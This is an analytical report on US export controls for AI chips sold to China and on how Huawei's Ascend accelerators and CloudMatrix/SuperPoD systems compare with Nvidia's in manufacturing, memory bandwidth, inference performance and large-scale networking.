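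TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States before exporting them, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they entered. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

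Those stored chips matter a lot for inference because of their memory bandwidth. At 4.8 TB per second each, they have more in total than the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025, even if every Ascend matched the 3.2 TB per second of the 910C, Huawei's best chip that year. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the permission they lacked was from the Chinese government.

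On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters. The halt cannot be attributed to US controls alone, because the January rule still allowed applications and Beijing was already holding chips back.

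### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. It applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

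Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with a "significant" volume of computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

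Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second each. The threshold counts only arithmetic, as the 2023 rule did, but the 760 H200s can read about 3,600 TB per second from memory, twice as much as the 220 B300s. A Chinese company that wants to serve users abroad without a licence therefore gets more decode capacity from older Nvidia chips, though 760 of them would support only a modest service.

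The remote-access rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not separate training from inference. The summary gives the aim as keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models on US chips, but the background section refers to computing power for "training or running" them. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Much of that work is inference, but the exemption depends on the application. A Chinese company that rents more than the threshold amount of computing to run a chatbot has no such exemption, even if it trains nothing there. Officials will review licences case by case and could treat inference more leniently, but the Bureau's explanation does not commit them to do so. The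 press release presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments, which also make no exception for inference.

Other parts of the rule restrict indirect ways of getting advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also limits how a foreign foundry can show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own inference accelerator made abroad on a newer process. The same document formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

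Congress may go further than the November rule. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (*The Washington Sun*, 2026).

### Whether to sell inference chips

Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By that reasoning, selling inference chips to Chinese companies keeps them using CUDA and stops their money from going to Huawei. H20 sales could do this while adding fairly little to China's capacity to train models, because each chip had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance for training.

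Opponents reply that the capacity to run models is itself a strategic asset. The number of AI agents a company or an army can put to work on software, research or hacking depends on how many tokens its chips can produce. Developers now also use inference to improve reasoning models, by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones. Writing those answers is decode, so a large stock of H20s can help a laboratory make better models as well as serve existing ones.

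If Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it makes, which seems likely while memory is scarce, imported Nvidia chips add to China's computing capacity without taking sales from Huawei. Imports could still slow Huawei by giving Chinese engineers less reason to move their software to its chips. The Chinese government seems to take that risk seriously, since it left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of computing power. Its import limits support Huang's belief that Nvidia sales create dependence, but they also mean that the US cannot create that dependence just by granting export licences.

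The case for selling the H200 is weaker than the case for selling the H20. The H200 has a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H20 but nearly seven times the arithmetic speed, so the buyer gains mostly in prefill and training. A policy meant to help China serve models while holding back its training would allow chips with the H20's high ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed, but the January 2026 rule allows chips with almost nine times the H20's arithmetic speed.

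## What an older process costs a single chip

US controls on chipmaking machines limit how many transistors SMIC can fit into a square millimetre, which affects arithmetic speed more than memory. A chip's peak arithmetic speed is its number of cores times the operations each core completes per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. CSET used this formula for Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose cores each do 8,704 operations per cycle. A version with 20 active cores running at 1.8 billion cycles a second reaches about 313 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A denser process fits more cores into the same area. Without one, a designer can add cores by using a larger die (the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) or by putting several dies in one package.

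### Density, die size and defects

N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, is SMIC's densest process in mass production. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, and measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. N+3 is closer in density to N6, TSMC's older 6-nanometre process, which Ahmad and Wagner measured at about 108 million on a budget phone chip.

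SMIC needs more steps than TSMC to reach that density. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, which takes quadruple patterning, while those in N6 are about 40 nanometres apart and need only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner also found just one type of basic circuit cell in the Kirin, with two fins per transistor. N6 also offers a three-fin cell, which takes more space but switches faster, so designers can use it where speed matters most. Chips made with equally dense processes can therefore differ in speed. Chinese press reports relayed by TrendForce say N+3 performs broadly like a 5-nanometre-class process, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

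Making the die larger is costly because defects fall more or less at random across a wafer. The simplest formula for yield, the share of dies without a defect, is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of phone dies of 137 square millimetres are good. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at the same rate only 12 per cent of dies of 800 square millimetres would be good.

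The formula helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. The table applies Epoch AI's example to both sizes on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Share without defects | Good dies per wafer | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
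| 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

With the smaller die, Huawei gets more than three times as many chips from each wafer and about twice as much working silicon. On a more mature process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the gain in working silicon would be only about 40 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is an assumption. Real yields can be higher than the formula gives, because chipmakers switch off faulty cores and sell the chip with the others working. CSET noted that the 910B has 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the first Ascend 910, and suggested poor yield as one possible reason.

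TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that low yields on large dies would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. But Epoch AI reports that one version of the Ascend 950 was already in mass production by then. Low yields evidently raise the cost of such chips without ruling them out, at least for a buyer with few alternatives.

Packaging is the other way to add silicon. A lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, so Nvidia and Huawei both join two dies in one package, on a base layer of fine wiring called an interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use two dies near the maximum size and eight stacks of HBM. Each extra part adds another chance of a bad connection, which can ruin good dies and scarce memory. In its estimates of past Ascend production, Epoch AI assumes that one package in five failed.

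### The chips side by side

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, excluding the speedup for matrices that contain many zeros. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT are two versions of the Ascend 950 with different memory. Huawei's figures for them come from Epoch AI and from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech in which the company's chairman presented its plans. The 910C's speed and bandwidth come from TrendForce (2025), the B200's figures from the cloud company DataCrunch, and the B300's from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

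| Chip | 8-bit (FP8) | 4-bit (FP4) | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | none; about 800 at 16 bits | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 7.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 | 8.0 |

Some publications give slightly higher numbers for Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, for example, lists 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B300, but Nvidia gives 108,000 trillion for a server with eight B300s, or 13,500 trillion each.

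Density accounts for only a small part of the B300's 6.75-fold lead over the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 has about twice the silicon area, and TSMC makes it on a process from its 5-nanometre family, which is roughly 1.2 times as dense as N+3. Area and density together explain a factor of about 2.4, and the remaining factor of 2.8 comes from circuit design, clock speed and power. The B300 is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, which is made on the same process, partly because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 8-bit integer speed. In FP8, which Nvidia did not improve, the B300's lead over the Ascend 950 is 4.5-fold.

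McGuire pointed out that the Ascend 950 scores lower than the 910C on total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, and suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips. The score fell 38 per cent, from about 12,800 to 8,000, while the area of the dies fell 40 per cent. The smaller dies can therefore explain almost all of the drop, which fits McGuire's suggestion if Huawei shrank them because of poor yields. Huawei also used some of the new chip's area for features that make it easier to program. A service that can run its model in 4-bit numbers still gets more performance from the 950, because the 910C cannot use its arithmetic units at that precision.

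### What the roofline predicts

By the roofline rule, the B300 should be close to 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in prefill but only about 2 times as fast in decode. Suppose a model uses 20 billion weights for each token, stored at 4 bits each, or 10 GB. A 5,000-token prompt then needs about 200 trillion operations. The table shows the shortest possible times in milliseconds. The last row assumes a KV cache of 0.2 GB per user.

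| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5,000 tokens | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Decode step, one user | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Decode step, 50 users | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The number of 950DTs needed to replace one B300 depends on the length of prompts and answers. If 50 users share each decode step and each wants a 500-token answer, one request takes 150 milliseconds of a 950DT's time, 100 for prefill and 50 for its share of decode. The same request takes 40 milliseconds on a B300, so one B300 does the work of almost four 950DTs. The ratio falls to 2.6 for 2,000-token answers and rises to 5.6 for 100-token answers. The 950DT is therefore poorly suited to summarising long documents and much better suited to writing long answers to short questions.

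Very large batches also favour Nvidia. If a model's design shrinks the cache to 0.05 GB per user, arithmetic begins to limit the 950DT's decode speed at about 330 users, while memory bandwidth still limits the B300's. With 1,000 users, the B300's lead in decode grows from 2 times to about 2.7 times. Live services fall short of all these limits. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100, though its rated 16-bit speed is about 80 per cent of the H100's.

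### One die, two kinds of memory

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same processor dies. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, with a cheaper memory called HiBL 1.0. He presented the 950DT as a chip for decode and training, with a faster memory called HiZQ 2.0. He scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth.

Prefill benefits little from fast memory. In the example above, the 950PR needs 6 milliseconds to read the weights and 100 to do the arithmetic, so the 950DT's extra bandwidth would save almost no time. In decode, the same bandwidth makes the 950DT two and a half times as fast as the 950PR. An operator can run prefill on 950PRs and then send each user's cache to a 950DT. At about 1 TB per second in each direction, sending a 0.2 GB cache takes a fifth of a millisecond.

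This arrangement saves HBM, which Huawei has trouble getting. If 950DTs did all the work, each request with a 500-token answer would take 150 milliseconds of 950DT time. With 950PRs handling prefill, it takes only 50 milliseconds, so the same number of 950DTs can serve three times as many requests. For 2,000-token answers, they can serve only 1.5 times as many. The split therefore helps a country short of HBM most when prompts are long and answers are short, which is also where each Ascend is weakest compared with a B300.

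Sources disagree about what HiBL 1.0 is. Xu called it Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch also says that CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, may have designed something between the two. The 950PR's memory capacity and bandwidth are also uncertain. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the chip has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB per second of bandwidth, less than the 128 GB and 1.6 TB per second in the table. Lower bandwidth would hardly affect prefill.

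*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for serving leading models at large scale. That objection applies to a chip that handles both prefill and decode, but much less to one that only does prefill.

The 950DT still needs fast memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Earlier that month, Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM.

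### Who made the 910C

Huawei designed the 910C, but samples of it contained foreign parts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights took apart several and found TSMC processor dies and an older type of HBM, with components from Samsung and SK Hynix. A year earlier, it had found a TSMC die in a 910B. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (April 2025), Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained used TSMC dies. They say Huawei got around the US ban by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

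These findings conflict with CSET's account, in which SMIC made the 910B. CSET relied on earlier reports, and the physical evidence is stronger for the chips that investigators examined. But a few samples cannot show where every die came from. SemiAnalysis, which published both articles by Patel and colleagues, counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's output. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of these chips, and that the number made entirely in China is unknown.

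SemiAnalysis's own estimates are consistent with McGuire's suggestion. It estimates that TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies. The chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million, counting one die for each 910B and two for each 910C. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered all of those shipments, even if a fifth of the packages failed.

The 910C's performance in use is good evidence that Huawei can design and connect chips, and it shows that a 7-nanometre chip can serve large models. But it is weak evidence that Chinese factories can make the dies and memory for such a chip. The Ascend 950 is a better test of that, because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC.

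### Older processes outside China

Two American designs show how a chip made with an older process can decode quickly without HBM. Both use SRAM, memory built from transistors on the processor die. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of space.

Groq's first chip, which GlobalFoundries made on a 14-nanometre process, has about 230 MB of SRAM and no external memory. By Groq's figures, it reads that memory at about 80 TB per second, ten times the B300's bandwidth. Reading 10 GB of weights at that rate takes 0.125 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 milliseconds on a 950DT, so one user could get answers much faster. But storing a model with 70 GB of weights takes more than 300 Groq chips, while a single 950DT can hold the whole model. The Groq chips also have to pass results to one another for every token.

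Corsair, an accelerator card that the US company d-Matrix announced in 2024, uses TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which is about as dense as SMIC's N+3. According to d-Matrix, each card has 2 GB of SRAM with 150 TB per second of bandwidth, and up to 256 GB of slower LPDDR memory. A 70 GB model fits in the SRAM of 35 cards. It also fits in one card's LPDDR, but decodes far more slowly from there.

In principle, Chinese companies could copy this approach, since it needs neither EUV machines nor HBM, but it would use many of SMIC's wafers. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 3.2 MB of SRAM per square millimetre in the Kirin's largest cache. At that density, a 400-square-millimetre die containing only memory would hold about 1.3 GB, so a 70 GB model would need more than 50 dies. SRAM could give very fast answers to customers who pay extra, but serving a whole population this way would be expensive.

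### Stacking logic

Huawei's long-term answer to the density limit is LogicFolding, which splits a block of logic between two stacked dies. Hybrid bonding joins the dies by connecting their copper pads directly, which allows far more connections than solder does. The same area can then hold up to twice as many transistors, and some signals travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long way across one.

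Huawei is starting with phone chips. For the Kirin it planned for 2026, it reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 per cent less power and a 13 per cent faster clock. Epoch AI notes that the power and speed figures come from different settings, so a phone cannot have both gains at once. Huawei also aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers, while chip factories usually count only one layer. AMD's MI450X accelerator would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 if counted Huawei's way, compared with the 295 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculate for Huawei in 2031.

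A large accelerator is much harder to stack than a phone chip. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, the figure would be about 12 per cent. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of this loss. Heat is another problem, because a phone chip draws about 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. But Huawei can still buy many of the machines for hybrid bonding, because US export controls do not cover them.

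Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. Huawei plans to double 4-bit speed with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on SMIC's N+3 process and the 970 to move to one only about 20 per cent denser. Without better circuits or faster clocks, quadrupling the speed would therefore take about 3.3 times the silicon, or some 2,700 square millimetres per chip. That is well above the B300's area, and SMIC would have to make the chip with lower yields. Even if Huawei meets its targets, the 970 will do 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, slightly fewer than the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

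Nvidia is also using larger packages and stacked dies, but it starts from denser processes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips in 2028 to stack two layers made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. That would give them more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, compared with 137 million for the Ascend 970.

The gap in memory bandwidth could be smaller. Huawei plans 14.4 TB per second for the 970, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell and 22 for Nvidia's Rubin. At that bandwidth, Huawei would be closer to Nvidia in decode than in prefill. Huawei's suppliers would need to make memory between HBM3E and HBM4 in performance by the end of 2028, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

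## Joining many weaker chips into one system

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them, mainly in scale-up domains. A scale-up domain is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei designed that system's successor for up to 8,192. According to Huawei, Xu said the aim is to meet demand with the manufacturing processes "practically available" to mainland China. Epoch AI says large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

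### Inside CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, and the other four hold only network switches. Copper cables carry data within racks, and optical fibre carries it between them.

Each server has seven switch chips, and each of those has a link to each of 16 larger switches in the communication racks. Each larger switch has 48 ports, one for each server. Together, the links leaving a server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so the network is "non-blocking", meaning all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

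A 910C can send about 0.4 TB per second to the rest of the system, less than half the 0.9 TB per second of a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72. But the Blackwell GPU's bandwidth falls to 0.1 TB per second beyond its rack of 72.

The serving software divides the chips and memory into three pools. A group of 16 chips in the prefill pool handles each prompt and sends the resulting KV cache over a second, slower network to a group of 160 chips in the decode pool. The third pool is the servers' ordinary memory, which stores caches from earlier requests. If a user continues a long conversation, the prefill chips can fetch the old cache instead of computing it again. When 90 per cent of the prompt tokens were already in the store, prefill throughput rose 2.28-fold. Every chip can reach the store equally fast, so the software can send a request to any free chip. Operators can also move chips between pools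 as prompts or answers get longer.

The decode group is so large because the model has many experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and most of its layers contain 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In a small group, each chip would have to store many experts and read most of them at every step. CloudMatrix puts one expert on each of the decode group's 320 dies, an arrangement called 320-way expert parallelism. The dies hold the 256 experts, 32 copies of the shared expert and 32 extra copies of the busiest experts to spread their load.

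In each of these layers, a decode step goes as follows:

1. Each die computes attention for its own users' tokens and picks eight experts for each token.
2. It sends each token, as a message of about 7.5 KB, to the dies that hold those experts.
3. The experts process the tokens and send back results of about 14 KB each.
4. The first die combines the results and passes them to the next layer.

With 96 requests per chip, the group serves 15,360 requests at once, and each expert receives tokens from about 480 of them on average. The die holding an expert reads its weights once for all 480 requests, but stores the KV caches of only 48. Expert parallelism therefore shares each weight read across a very large batch without filling any one die's memory.

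Joining many chips requires constant communication between them. In a test with 256 dies, sending the tokens out took 152 microseconds and collecting the results took 149. Over R1's 58 expert layers, that adds up to about 17 milliseconds per step, though the software overlaps some of this with computation. The same exchanges took 194 and 360 microseconds on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market, or about 32 milliseconds per step.

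### The results of 2025

Zuo and colleagues tested R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They converted the model from FP8 to INT8 because the 910C has no FP8 arithmetic. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service.

In prefill, each chip processed 5,655 tokens a second from 4,096-token prompts. The projected rate is 6,688 if the work is divided perfectly among the experts. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, with 49.4 milliseconds between tokens for each user. The decode figures rely on multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts an extra token and checks it in the next step. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 per cent of these predictions were right.

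| Limit per token | Prompt and answer, tokens | Requests per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 and 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 | 21 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 and 256 | 112 | 2,360 | 21 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 96 | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 24 | 974 | 41 |
| 15 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 8 | 538 | 67 |

To answer each user about three times as fast, the operator has to spend 3.6 times as much chip time on each token.

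Zuo and colleagues emphasise compute efficiency, which they calculate by dividing throughput by the chip's peak arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Their figures imply a peak of about 1,500 for the 910C in INT8, compared with 1,979 for the H100 in FP8. The table shows their comparison with an H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program. The last row shows throughput divided by memory bandwidth instead.

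| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens/s | 5,655 | 6,288 |
| Prefill, tokens/s per TFLOPS | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Decode, tokens/s | 1,943 | 2,172 |
| Decode, tokens/s per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| Decode, tokens/s per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 607 | 648 |

The 910C produced more tokens per TFLOPS than the H100, but fewer tokens per chip. The two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, so the 910C scores well in decode partly because it lacks arithmetic units that would sit idle there. An H20 that decoded as fast as an H100 would score 6.7 times as high, only because Nvidia had disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. Tokens per TFLOPS is more useful for prefill, where it shows that Huawei's software kept the arithmetic units busy. But operators need to know how many tokens a chip produces, and the H100 produced about 11 per cent more in both stages, though its users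 waited slightly longer for each token in decode.

### From test to live service

Huawei Cloud runs its live service on CloudMatrix 384 with a system called xDeepServe. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) reports a peak of 2,400 tokens a second per 910C at about 50 milliseconds per token, the same figures Zhang Ping'an quoted. The conditions were favourable, as every prompt and every answer had about 2,000 tokens, all prefill finished before decode began, and 90 per cent of the guessed tokens were right. Each step took about 95 milliseconds and yielded 1.9 tokens per user.

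Real requests were much longer, averaging 13,000 tokens for prompts and 2,100 for answers. On 16 servers, users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later token, or about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for most uses, but the team doesn't report throughput for this load, so the cost per token is unknown.

The service also runs some of its prefill on older 910B chips, which frees 910Cs for decode. In one test, the team also put attention and experts on separate dies, 480 for attention and 288 for experts. Throughput was again about 2,400 tokens a second per chip, so the split brought no visible gain.

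### Against Nvidia's GB200

In September 2025 the research organisation LMSYS published results for the same model family on the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reports 26,156 tokens a second per GPU in prefill and 13,386 in decode. The table compares these figures with Huawei's decode result for the most similar prompt length.

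| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200, higher precision | GB200, lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | mostly INT8 | 16-bit attention, FP8 experts | FP8 attention, FP4 experts |
| Prefill, tokens/s per chip | 5,655 | 18,471 | 26,156 |
| Prompt length in prefill test | 4,096 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Decode, tokens/s per chip | 2,360 | 9,087 | 13,386 |
| Prompt length in decode test | 2,048 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
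| Multi-token prediction | yes | no | no |

A GB200 GPU therefore did 3.3 to 4.6 times as much prefill as a 910C and 3.9 to 5.7 times as much decode. The tests were not equivalent, because Nvidia's prefill result benefited from shorter prompts, which take less work per token, and Huawei's decode result benefited from multi-token prediction. Nvidia's test also had no strict limit on waiting time. If LMSYS's batch of 1,408 requests was for each GPU, users waited about 105 milliseconds per token, twice as long as in Huawei's test. But LMSYS found that cutting the batch to 768 reduced throughput by only about a tenth. At that size, a GPU would produce roughly 12,000 tokens a second with a wait of 64 milliseconds per token, still five times the 910C's output.

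If every chip did only decoding at these rates, the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix would produce about 906,000 tokens a second and the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 about 867,000. Huawei could match one Nvidia rack by using more than five times as many chips and far more electricity. Joining the chips lets them serve a very large model quickly but does not make up for a shortage of chips.

Both results are now out of date. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems and put Ascend 950 systems into commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 950 can calculate in FP8 and FP4, so it does not need the conversion to INT8. Nvidia has moved on to the GB300 and Rubin. A GB300 rack produced the 9,228 tokens a second per GPU in Epoch AI's software comparison while giving each user about 35 tokens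 a second, much more than each user received in LMSYS's test.

### Pods of 8,192 chips

The full-size Ascend 950 system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. It takes up 128 racks and about 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that the machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July had only 16 racks and 1,024 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a demonstration unit of the same size for an October conference, with a listed peak of 2 million trillion 4-bit operations a second. That is what 1,024 chips provide, and a full pod would reach eight times as much. There is still no public evidence that all 8,192 chips work well together.

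CloudMatrix's network design cannot connect 8,192 chips with its current switches, because its 48 servers already fill the 48 ports of every large switch. With eight chips per server, the same design would need switches with 1,024 ports. The alternative is to add more layers of switches, each with enough links to carry everything the chips send at once. Most of those links would be optical, because the pod is too large for copper.

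Huawei instead gives up full bandwidth between distant chips. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which links 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a block of 1,024. Another layer of switches joins eight blocks into the pod. Compared with a non-blocking network, the design needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules. Neighbouring chips have direct cables, but distant ones share links that can become congested. Huawei's advertised bandwidth, about 1 TB per second per chip in each direction, is therefore the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, and less may reach a distant chip. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the pod to the other.

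Training tolerates this well if the software keeps the heaviest traffic local. Liao and colleagues found that about 97 per cent of the traffic in training one large model came from exchanges that can stay among nearby chips, and that training ran within 7 per cent of its speed on a non-blocking network. These results are weak evidence about inference, because exchanges with experts made up only 1.5 per cent of the training traffic, whereas the xDeepServe team found that they took about 36 per cent of decode time.

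Inference works acceptably on this design for a different reason. One copy of a model needs only a small part of the pod. A 160-chip decode group fits in three racks, and an operator can serve more users by running more groups, which exchange little data. A full pod has room for about 50 groups, but they would work almost as well in eight separate systems of 1,024 chips. Increasing the pod to 8,192 chips therefore adds little for serving a model the size of R1. It could help more with training, or with future models that have many more experts.

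Epoch AI suggests that experts could also be spread more widely because their messages are small, so how fast a chip handles messages matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The CloudMatrix tests support this. With 256 dies, each sent tokens to experts at only 54 GB per second over links rated at 196. The harder problem is that every die must wait for the slowest one. The xDeepServe team measured a typical delay of 312 microseconds for collecting results and a worst case of 2,939. In one layer, the busiest expert received 30 times as many tokens as the average. Copying such experts to other dies cut the time per step by more than 40 per cent.

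Larger pods also contain more parts that can fail. A version of the next system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips would have needed 40,000 conventional optical modules, about ten per chip. Huawei says it has replaced them with 5,500 larger optical units close to the processors, and claims that the system will be available 99.8 per cent of the time, which still allows 17 hours of downtime a year. TechNode reports that the first Ascend 960 is now due in early 2027, ahead of schedule. The largest planned pod has 15,488 of these chips in 220 racks, according to *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026).

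ChinaTechNews gives an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for a system of 1,000 Ascend 950s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a full pod would have one about every 37 hours. Huawei's 300-hour figure may be optimistic. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to one every 50 hours for 1,000 chips, though some of those may not have been hardware failures. The UB-Mesh design includes one spare chip for every 64, which can replace one that fails.

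When a chip fails in a live service, the damage depends on how many chips run each copy of the model. One failed chip can stop its whole decode group, because the other chips need the expert it holds. Early versions of xDeepServe then restarted everything, including prefill. Later versions can continue with fewer chips, or repeat the last step after a brief network fault. If a pod has 50 separate groups, losing one removes 2 per cent of capacity until it recovers. If a single copy of a model used all 8,192 chips, the same failure could interrupt every user.

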